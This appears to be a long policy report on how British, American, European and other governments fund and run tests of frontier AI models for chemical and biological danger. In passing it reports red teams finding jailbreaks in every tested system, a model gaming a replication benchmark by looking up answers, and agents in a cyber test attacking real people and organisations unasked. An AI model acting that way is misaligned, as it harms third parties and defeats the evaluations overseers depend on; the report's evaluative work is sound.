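HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £165 million for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative, of which £100 million goes to an AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is an independent nonprofit, separate from the AI Security Institute, so its funding is not the institute's missing biology budget. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will begin by using AI to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. This work is useful, but it doesn't test whether a chatbot could help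 someone make a weapon.

The lab's other backers are two of the companies whose models UK AISI tests. OpenAI has promised it £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The credits presumably cost the companies less than their face value, since a company pays only the expense of running its own model, not the price it charges customers. In the Cabinet Office announcement, none of this support is promised to UK AISI.

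### The Chem-Bio team

UK AISI calls the group that does this work Chem-Bio. In October 2026, the team published the paper by Maiwald and colleagues and another by Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*. Together, the papers list 12 people from the institute, about an eighth of its staff in May, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. The real team could be smaller, because some authors may be engineers who help several teams, or larger, because people who work only on secret tests would not appear.

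The outside authors came from SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, and two worked independently. Four of *ReproBAIT*'s eleven authors came from SecureBio, which also tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and helped to build Anthropic's virology tasks. Few people understand both virology and language models, so it makes sense for companies and governments to consult the same ones. But agreement between a company's test and a government's test is slightly weaker evidence when SecureBio helped with both.

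Some of the cost also falls outside the institute. The models for the paper by Maiwald and colleagues ran on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the government funds through its research agency. Even complete accounts for UK AISI might not include such spending.

The institute works closely with national security agencies to prepare for new threats. Its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI official at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. These links probably help a Chem-Bio team in particular, because knowing which obstacles stop real attackers requires secret information that a university or a startup doesn't have.

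UK AISI's links with government laboratories are harder to trace. The defence laboratory Dstl and the UK Health Security Agency both belong to the new biosecurity initiative, but the Cabinet Office does not mention either of them testing AI models. UK AISI has checked some AI-written laboratory instructions in a real laboratory, but did not name the laboratory when it reported the results.

### From access to report

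AISI describes its methods most clearly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which it published in December 2025 after two years of testing. The report and the institute's other publications together show roughly how a test proceeds.

1. The developer gives the institute access to a model, often before release. The institute needs a version that will attempt the tasks. In its cyber tests, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, it works with some safety filters disabled.
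2. Software puts private sets of questions to the model, usually ten times each because answers vary. Other AI models mark the answers, and staff compare the scores with those of human experts who answered the same questions.
3. The model attempts longer tasks, such as writing a full set of laboratory instructions or using biology software. For a few of the most serious risks, the institute also brings in specialists to probe the model, or recruits people for an uplift study.
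4. A red team plays the part of an attacker and tries to get past the safeguards. When The New York Times visited, four specialists were working on a chatbot that at first refused to help with a biological weapon. With the help of an automated tool, they eventually got their answer.
5. Staff compare what the model can do with capability thresholds, including the ones that the developer wrote for itself.
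6. The institute sends its findings to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. Some findings also go to government agencies, and the public sees a selection.

The government pays for an independent test, but in the fifth step part of the result is measured against the company's own thresholds. If a developer rewords a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in 2026, the same evidence from the institute can have different implications for the release. The institute can tell the developer that it disagrees, but it cannot overrule the developer or delay the launch.

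The whole process can be quick. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks. UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. This was a cyber test, and a laboratory study with novices could not be done as quickly.

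### What the agreements give each side

All of this access depends on voluntary agreements. UK AISI has announced partnerships with several developers, but its short descriptions of them list the subjects and few of the terms. In September 2025, it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI on model security as a voluntary collaboration. In December 2025, it signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Its partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

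The descriptions leave out the terms that would matter most for judging a biological test: how many days the institute gets before a release, whether the developer must supply a helpful-only model, and whether the developer can stop the institute from publishing a result or only ask it to remove dangerous details. A developer could write "UK AISI tested the model" in a system card whether the institute spent three days on a model that refuses questions or six weeks on one that answers everything.

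According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not receive information about how companies train and build their top models. They can see what a model does but not, for instance, how much virology its developer put into the training data. Knowing this would help them judge whether a surprising score reflects real ability.

These agreements give developers free testing by people with security clearances and no commercial interest in the result, and developers can fix the flaws before an attacker finds them. They can also mention the institute in a system card, which reassures readers. Voluntary cooperation may also make a legal requirement look less necessary.

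The institute gets access to models before their public release, sometimes without their filters. This also gives the government advance warning of what is coming. In April 2024, Britain and the United States widened this access by agreeing that their institutes would test models together, share access to them and exchange staff.

A developer that declines testing before release breaks no law. The institute can still test a closed model after its release, like any other customer, but it would lose early access and, probably, access to the version without safeguards. It needs nobody's permission to test an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. In July 2026, the institute and CAISI jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

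Muthupandiyan and colleagues wanted to include Claude Fable 5 in their October paper, but it refused the tasks, so they used the strongest models that would attempt them. The paper does not say whether anyone asked Anthropic for a version less likely to refuse, but the episode shows that a government institute with an agreement can face the same refusals as other testers.

Developers now have a better argument for declining. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an attack nobody had asked for, and announced changes to the security of its tests. The cyber test gave the agents open access to the internet, which a set of biology questions doesn't need. Still, a company considering lending out a helpful-only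 model would want to know how the security has changed.

The institute's need to keep developers cooperating could also affect what it publishes. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that it does not aim to compare specific models or developers. This is reasonable on security grounds, because a comparison could show people which chatbot is easiest to misuse, but it is also what a company would ask for.

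### What the tests found, 2024–2025

The institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests of five models that it identified only by colours. It asked them more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, and several models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. All five were highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards. These models are now well behind the frontier. The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 followed at the end of the year.

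By December 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 systems. The table gives the main biology and chemistry results from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

| Test | Design | Result | Not stated with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | Two private sets of more than 280 questions each, on biology and on chemistry | Best models up to 60 percent above the experts' score in biology | Number of experts |
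| Troubleshooting questions | Part of the same sets, about experiments that go wrong | Best models almost 90 percent above the experts | Number of experts |
| Troubleshooting from images | Three tasks, 20 attempts per model | Models first beat experts in mid-2025 | Number of experts, exact tasks |
| Laboratory instructions written by models | Scored out of 10, where less than 5 means that an essential part is missing | First feasible instructions in late 2024 | How many instructions a laboratory checked |
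| Laboratory instructions written by non-experts | One group with AI models, one with only the internet | 4.7 times higher odds of feasible instructions with a model | Number of people, success rate of either group |
| Novices in the laboratory | Novices with access to a model attempted hard tasks | Novices "can succeed" | Number of people, tasks, comparison group |

The percentages in the first two rows are relative to the experts' scores. The experts scored only 38 percent on the biology questions, so a model that did 60 percent better scored about 61 percent. On troubleshooting in biology, the experts scored 44 percent and the best models scored a little over 80. These are large leads, but a model that scores 61 percent still gets many questions wrong.

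The experts may not have been an ideal comparison group either. Most held PhDs in relevant subjects, but the institute also accepted people with equivalent experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone with that background might have very little idea why a cell culture died. If the group included many such people, an AI model's higher score would mean less. AISI also used AI models to mark the answers, and describes checking the quality of this marking as a significant focus of its work.

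Models did worse at tasks with many connected steps. One test asked them to design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA that genetic engineers use routinely. Models learned to find the right sequences in online databases but still struggled to complete a whole design, for example by putting the pieces in the wrong order. The institute still thought that AI might cut such work from weeks to days.

### The 4.7 figure

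In the report's best-known result, people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing feasible instructions than those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Much of the coverage reported these odds as likelihood. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* said that AI made success "almost five times more likely".

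The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so odds 4.7 times higher do not make success 4.7 times as likely. If 10 percent of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times higher would mean that about 34 percent of the AI group did, which is 3.4 times as many. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82 percent, or 1.6 times as many. The increase would be close to fivefold only if hardly anyone succeeded without AI. The report does not give either group's success rate alongside the result, so readers can't tell how much more likely the AI group was to succeed.

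Either way, this result was not a fluke from a tiny sample. If 2.8 to 7.9 is the usual 95 percent interval, one that narrow would normally need at least 130 or so results in each of two equal groups. One person may have written several sets of instructions, so there could have been fewer people than results. But the study still looks much larger than RAND's comparison of twelve teams, and the effect is clearly above zero even at the low end of the interval.

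The outcome, however, was a written document. The institute used laboratory work to check a selection of AI-written instructions and confirm that its scoring made sense. It does not report that the non-experts carried out their own instructions, so Transformer overstated the work when it said that the institute had tested the capability in a real laboratory.

The institute's internal studies did involve laboratory work, and they are the part of the report that most needs more detail. AISI says novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have access to a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not say how many novices took part, how many succeeded, or how novices without a model did. The model may have helped, or the most motivated people may have both asked it more questions and worked more carefully. The novice laboratory trial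 published in 2026 used random assignment to separate explanations like these.

The institute withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is reasonable. But the number of people in a study seems much less likely to help anyone make a weapon. The institute could publish the size of each group, the success rates and whether it assigned people at random, without naming the virus. It said it aimed to make more of its laboratory results available.

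The institute found a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for many different requests, in every system it had tested. It took about 10 minutes of expert work to get past one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for another system released six months later. This comparison covers only two systems, and the time an expert needs is a poor guide to how long a novice would take. It does suggest that a company can make its safeguards considerably harder to beat if it works on them. The institute found hardly any relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack.

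Since then, UK AISI has published evaluations of the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 by name, but its blog lists no equivalent evaluations of their biological knowledge. The institute presumably tests biology as well, and Anthropic named it as one of the outside testers of Mythos 5.2. Readers have to rely on developers to report what the institute concluded about a particular model's biological knowledge.

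### The Chem-Bio papers of October 2026

The two papers from October 2026 are much easier to check. Both are about specialised biological AI, such as programs that design proteins, and examine whether certain methods would keep it away from people who might misuse it.

Some developers of biological AI tools describe their methods in a paper but keep the code private, either to make money or to limit who can use the tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tested whether an AI coding agent could rebuild a tool from its description. They used ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures, and an unnamed commercial tool for designing molecules. Four AI models each had 12 hours, one graphics processor, the training data and no internet access. Each model made three attempts at each tool with only the paper's abstract and three with the whole paper, for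 a total of 72 attempts.

All four models matched the commercial tool on the chosen measure, the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. On ProteinMPNN, Claude Opus 5's best attempt with the full paper scored 112.5 percent of the original's result, and the other three models' best attempts scored between 82 and 98 percent. An attempt cost between about $13 and $31 on average. Claude optimised for one score, which the original scientists had no particular reason to do, so its higher result does not show that it built a better tool.

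None of the models clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3, the most complex of the three. GPT-5.6 Sol scored around 100 percent, but when the researchers looked at what it had made, they found that it was looking up the answers in a table of known protein structures it had built. This is a good reason to have people who understand the biology read the output, because the attempt would have counted as a success on its score alone.

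ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, so the models may have memorized parts of it. Another AI model checked the 72 attempts for signs of this and flagged 24, most of them involving ProteinMPNN. Having the whole paper instead of the abstract raised the average score on ProteinMPNN by only 7.7 percentage points. The researchers concluded that withholding code does not by itself keep a tool under control. But they had given the agents the training data, which an outsider trying to copy a secret tool might not be able to get.

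A developer that wants to release a biological model openly can leave dangerous material out of its training data, hoping the model never learns it. Maiwald and colleagues tested this approach by training versions of a well-known protein model in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predictions about viral proteins and about as good on other proteins. The effect grew with model size.

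They then tried to undo the filtering by training the filtered models on the missing data. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might protect much bigger models better, but $80 would deter almost nobody. The estimate leaves out the work of finding and preparing the data, though most of the protein data is public. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they measured the models' skill at prediction, not their ability to cause harm.

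This is more cautious than the message that accompanied an earlier study of text-based models by Oxford, the nonprofit EleutherAI and the institute. The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Stephen Casper of UK AISI, a co-author, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald and colleagues agree that filtering resists tampering much better than safeguards added after training. But they calculate that someone with a suitable dataset could also reverse the protection in that study for less than $100.

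The institute deserves credit because its staff published a result that weakens a safeguard it had helped to promote. A company that relied on filtering to justify an open release would have had less reason to fund the work. The researchers withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for the extra training, since these could help someone repeat the process. They still published the number of tests, the size of the effects and the uncertainty around them, which shows that researchers can be careful about biology and still report their statistics.

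### Grants to other researchers

UK AISI also awards grants. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per grant. An earlier programme on systemic safety, which means protecting the institutions and services that AI affects, had the same limit and announced 20 recipients in April 2025. The largest programme is the Alignment Project, which works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026, it had £27 million from the institute and its partners and announced funding for 60 projects.

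Chemistry and biology do not appear in the headlines or summaries of the institute's grant announcements, so there is no sign that Challenge Fund money has gone to tests of dangerous biological knowledge. Some could have supported such tests indirectly, for example through a project on safeguards that used biological questions as its test case. Apart from the fund, in 2024 the institute offered a bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and paid the research group Epoch AI to interview researchers about the automation of AI research.

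A maximum of £200,000 would be a tight budget for a laboratory trial, so the institute is more likely to help create another benchmark than to find out what novices can do in a laboratory.

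## How do the United States, the European Union and other governments get these tests done?

Britain employs its own team of specialists to test AI models for chemical and biological dangers. The United States and the European Union buy more of that expertise from outside. American testers need the developers' consent to access their models, while the European Commission has had the legal power to demand access since August 2026.

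### CAISI's job and budget

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described its main job as largely unchanged: testing frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In autumn 2026, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI, but CAISI is still the more familiar name.

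CAISI has a small budget. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including at least $55 million for AI, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put CAISI's annual budget at about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, UK AISI. At that ratio, UK AISI would get roughly $80 million a year, and its £360 million in funding would last about six years.

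The Trump administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Part of the increase would pay for testing related to chemical and biological threats, though Gates and Szakal did not say how much. The same request would cut NIST's total budget by more than half, to $854 million. Congress sets the final budget, and in November, a month into that fiscal year, the Associated Press still reported the centre's annual funding as $10 million.

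CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, four days after he started. Tom's Hardware cited a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, although he had given up his shares in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

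### What developers agree to

CAISI can't force a company to hand over a model. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI renegotiated theirs to fit the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware counted them as every major American frontier lab.

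The agreements are voluntary, but they give testers good access to models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI can test models before release and in classified settings, with help from other parts of the government. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

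NIST did not say how many of those evaluations covered biology or chemistry. The total is also a poor measure of effort, because an afternoon of automated questions and a month of expert red teaming could each count as one evaluation.

The public used to see more of this work. In late 2024, the American and British institutes published biological results from their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. According to the Associated Press, CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

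Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The critics did not cite a known case of such interference, but outsiders could not detect it without published results. The need to keep dangerous details secret doesn't explain why CAISI would stop publishing altogether.

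### The August 2025 award

CAISI, with $10 million a year, can't employ a specialist in every field it tests, so NIST looked for outside firms that could build chemical and biological tests when CAISI needed them. In its call for bids, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, NIST said the work was new and had no existing contractor, and opened the competition to everyone. It also warned bidders that it had not yet secured the approvals it needed under the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting programme, and might have to cancel.

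NIST chose five suppliers on 14 August 2025. One was Battelle, a large nonprofit research organisation in Ohio that helps run several national laboratories. The other four, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science, also contributed to Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, so the government and the company it tests draw on much the same group of experts.

NIST's award notice (2025) gives a ceiling of $3 million, a first year from 18 August 2025 to 17 August 2026, and four further years that NIST can add one at a time. The five suppliers each signed a basic ordering agreement, not a grant. The agreement fixes the terms on which the government may buy something later. NIST doesn't owe a supplier anything until it places an order, and it may never place one.

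The ceiling is the most that NIST can order. An obligation is money it has legally committed to a particular order, and spending is what it has paid, which usually comes later as the supplier delivers the work. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, showed $331,800 in obligations to SecureBio in late 2025, or about 11 percent of the ceiling, all from one order dated 17 October. The entry covers only SecureBio, so the other four suppliers may have had larger orders or none.

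It isn't entirely clear whether the five suppliers share one $3 million ceiling or have $3 million each. NIST calls the figure the "total agreement ceiling value", which suggests they share it, but Federal Compass lists the full $3 million against SecureBio alone. If they share it and NIST takes up all four extra years, the whole group would get at most $600,000 a year on average. That would pay for some question sets and perhaps a modest study with people, but probably not for regular laboratory trials.

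Signature Science (2025), a subsidiary of the nonprofit Southwest Research Institute, advertised such trials when it announced its selection. Its services include laboratory uplift studies and red teaming, and it said the work could cover specialised biological and chemical models as well as chatbots. The announcement describes what CAISI could order, but doesn't show that CAISI has ordered any of it.

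It is not publicly clear whether NIST took up the first extra year, which would have begun on 18 August 2026. CAISI had lost its director the month before. If NIST let the agreements lapse, the suppliers could normally still finish work it had already ordered, but CAISI would need another way to buy new tests.

CAISI also gets tests through research partnerships. Since February 2025 it has had one with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers and in which Meta holds a large stake. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* described the first product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October 2026. The questions cover ordinary chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, because earlier benchmarks had concentrated on openly harmful requests.

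Scale tested about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They were typically about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. When a model recognised that a question could have harmful uses, it usually answered anyway, and whether it answered did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. DualChem therefore measures knowledge and, in part, safeguards.

Max Fenkell of Scale argued that governments need their own tests, because models learn from widely distributed tests and then score misleadingly well on them. The company kept the questions private for that reason. However, Scale also sells to the developers whose models it tested.

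### The TRAINS taskforce and the national laboratories

Some of the knowledge CAISI needs is secret, so consultancies can't sell it. In November 2024, the centre, then the US AI Safety Institute, set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to bring in people from elsewhere in the government. Its founding members included the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories.

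NIST says that the members regularly give feedback on CAISI's evaluations and that evaluators from across government may take part in them. This gives a small centre expertise cheaply, because other departments already pay these people. It also means that the government puts more into the tests than CAISI's $10 million. But the experts have other jobs, and their own departments decide how much time they can spare.

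*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended expanding the role of TRAINS. It proposed that CAISI lead tests of biological design tools (specialised AI programs for designing proteins or genetic sequences), with support from TRAINS and other countries' institutes, and that these tests include noncommercial tools. A university group that releases such a tool often has no safety team and no testing agreement with the government, so nobody else may be checking it.

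A national laboratory can also work with a developer directly. In July 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico announced an experiment to test whether GPT-4o could help people with routine biology in a real laboratory. They planned to include experts and novices, who would be able to show the model their work and talk to it instead of typing. The tasks were standard and harmless, chosen to stand in for more dangerous work.

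Los Alamos has laboratories, biologists and security clearances in one place, which few outside evaluators can offer. OpenAI and Los Alamos did not say how they would divide the cost, and neither seems to have published full results. Battelle, one of CAISI's five suppliers, is also one of the three institutions that own the company that manages Los Alamos.

### A federal testing order that leaves out biology

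In May 2026, the press reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of AI models before release. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026), concerned hacking and made developers' participation voluntary. In it, he told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

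The order does not authorise licensing or compulsory approval of new models, and its testing provisions do not mention biology or chemistry. A model that is excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking could therefore fall outside the scheme. For biological tests, the government still depends on CAISI's separate agreements.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the White House had not disclosed the document, the measurements or the date companies would start. It still had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

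The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake. It proposed that federally funded research centres assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers, because their government contracts restrict outside work. The federation acknowledges that its proposal would add time and expense. The proposal is about cyber tests, but it could also suit biology, where experts without commercial clients are hard to find.

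The government may yet extend its plans to biology. On 4 October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it until early February 2027 to recommend how the government should oversee AI. At its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to examine three kinds of risk, including biosecurity and other dual-use applications, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton discussed requiring companies to report incidents. Such reports come after something has gone wrong, so they would not replace tests before release.

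### The European Union's contractors

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act through its AI Office. Like CAISI, the office sought outside specialists. In 2025, it advertised a contract called Technical Assistance for AI Safety, divided into six lots with a total budget of about €9 million. Lot 1 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

A consortium led by FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that researches AI safety, won Lot 1. The other members were SecureBio; SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses how companies manage AI risks; GovAI, a British research centre on AI policy; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in security threats; and Equistamp, which builds and runs AI evaluations (SecureBio, 2026).

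SecureBio did not give the value of the lot. If the six lots were the same size, each would be worth about €1.5 million over three years, or €500,000 a year for six organisations to share. The lots may well differ in size, so this is a rough estimate, but a contract on this scale probably could not pay for many large studies with human participants.

Over the three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, for the Commission's use and write new ones where there are gaps. It will also check the tests' quality, partly by giving them to human experts for comparison, and build software to run them consistently.

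Existing tests are the quickest to deliver but may be the least useful. Frontier models already score far above the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, so the Commission would learn little from seeing another model do the same. The new tests matter more, especially if they cover practical skills that models have not yet mastered. They will take longer to deliver, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime.

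### The Commission's power to test models itself

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including by evaluating models itself. It can evaluate a model if the developer's answers to a request for information are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the law. It can also do so to investigate a serious, large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

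The European Commission can ask for access to a model through the same kind of software connection that customers use, or through other technical means, including the source code. It may first hold a structured discussion with the developer about the developer's own tests and safeguards. A developer that fails to provide access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

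It's less clear that this would get the Commission the helpful-only model that biological testers want, because the Act does not mention such models. A developer might offer its ordinary product and argue that it had met its obligation. The Commission would then have to argue that a proper evaluation needs a version that answers the testers' questions. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has used this power on a biological question.

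The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, but the Act requires them to be independent of AI providers. SecureBio can supply the Commission with tests, but its work with OpenAI and Anthropic makes it doubtful whether it could also formally evaluate either company's models.

### Consent or legal power

The American and European arrangements look quite different on paper, though both depend on a small pool of outside specialists.

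| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the expertise | CAISI's staff, five suppliers, Scale AI and experts from other agencies | AI Office staff and the FAR.AI consortium |
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements | Legal power, backed by fines |
| Usual timing | Often before release | Aimed mainly at models already on the EU market |
| Version of the model | Frequently one with reduced or removed safeguards | Open to dispute |
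| Results | CAISI has stopped publishing | No general duty to publish |
| Known money | Up to $10 million a year for all of CAISI's work | About €9 million for all six lots |

For biological tests, the American arrangement is probably better as long as everyone cooperates. CAISI can often get access to a model before its public release, in a version that answers dangerous questions, and can bring in people with secret knowledge of real threats. Developers that volunteer also have less reason to involve lawyers.

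The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on goodwill from both sides. Developers can decline to take part, as they can in Britain, and the current administration or a new one could change CAISI's priorities or close it. CAISI has no permanent legal basis of its own. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that some members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one but that none had passed.

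The European Commission's power to demand access to a model matters most when a company refuses to provide it. Even if the Commission never uses this power, it may give developers a reason to cooperate earlier. But a legal right to test a model is of little use without a good test and people who can interpret the result. The Commission might also discover a problem only after millions of people have had access to the model.

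Neither arrangement makes much information public. The AI Act protects companies' confidential information, and the Commission can act on a result without publishing the details. The public may therefore learn what a government's biological tests found mainly from the developer's system card, as already happens in Britain.

### The international network of institutes

Other governments could save money by sharing tests and methods. A network formed for this purpose has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members met in Seoul in the summer of 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice, according to UK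 AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, is meant to help outside evaluators run existing tests. It contains sensible advice for anyone using a biology benchmark: to keep questions private where possible, to avoid tests on which every leading model already scores highly, and to check automatic marking against human judgement on a sample of answers.

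But the guide covers only automated tests, mostly sets of questions. It leaves out safeguard tests, agentic evaluations, expert assessment and uplift studies, which provide most of the evidence in a difficult biological decision. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, so a small country that followed it could measure what a model knows about virology but would get no help in deciding whether the score meant the model was dangerous. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators are likely to start with them, and it may cover the other methods later.

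Two members have written about problems in biological testing. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods while withholding sensitive material, such as the questions in a chemical or biological test. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to first decide which results would change what happens next. That advice would also be useful to governments that test models without saying how they would respond to a bad result.

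### The group that includes Chinese evaluators

China does not belong to the network, although Chinese companies make some of the strongest open-weight models. But Chinese evaluators do join evaluators from the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States in the working group that NTI convenes with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. SecureBio gives the group technical advice.

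The group does not test models, certify other people's tests or decide whether a company should release anything. Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards or laboratory instructions. NTI does not publish the membership list, and participants may not reveal who said what.

These rules exclude much of what evaluators would most like to know about one another's work. But the group probably could not exist without them, because an American or Chinese evaluator could get into serious trouble for giving unpublished information about biological weapons to a foreign counterpart.

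One of the group's planned exercises could be particularly useful for finding out why evaluators disagree. Participants will take the same finding, either invented or already published, and decide what it should mean for a model's safeguards and release. They will then work out whether they disagree about the evidence, the likely attacker or the level of risk that should trigger action. RAND and Gryphon gave different accounts of the same experiment in 2023 and 2024, so disagreement between evaluators in four jurisdictions would not be surprising.

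### State-run testing in China

Very little is public about whether the Chinese government tests models for biological risks. Its internet regulator requires companies to assess chatbots before offering them to the public, but those checks mostly cover political and other prohibited content. In its AI safety framework of September 2025, the government recognised that AI could spread knowledge of biological and chemical weapons, but it has not published a testing programme comparable to Britain's.

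The closest public example is Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with government backing. In July 2025, it published an AI risk management framework with Concordia AI, and test results for Chinese and foreign models that covered biology and chemistry. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models had reached the early-warning level for those fields. The laboratory also trains its own AI models, so it is closer to a publicly funded developer than to UK AISI.

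Chinese security agencies may well do more testing in secret, as Western agencies do. NIST's 2027 budget request includes money for CAISI to analyse leading Chinese models, but the joint test of Kimi K3 by CAISI and UK AISI covered hacking but not biology.

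## Who are the outside evaluators, and how are they paid?

Most of the organisations that sell biological and chemical testing to governments also sell it to AI developers. They include consultancies, defence contractors and nonprofits, and recruitment firms supply some of the participants in the tests. SecureBio has disclosed much more about its income than the others, so its disclosures give the clearest view of how the business works.

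### What each kind of evaluator sells

Deloitte, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, entered this work by buying Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had red-teamed Anthropic's early models and marked the answers in OpenAI's first study. On 29 April 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had acquired "substantially all of the assets" of Gryphon, whose scientists, programmers and policy specialists moved to Deloitte. Edwards (2024) reported in *Deloitte Buys Gryphon Scientific in Biosecurity and Public Health Capability Expansion Push* that the price was undisclosed.

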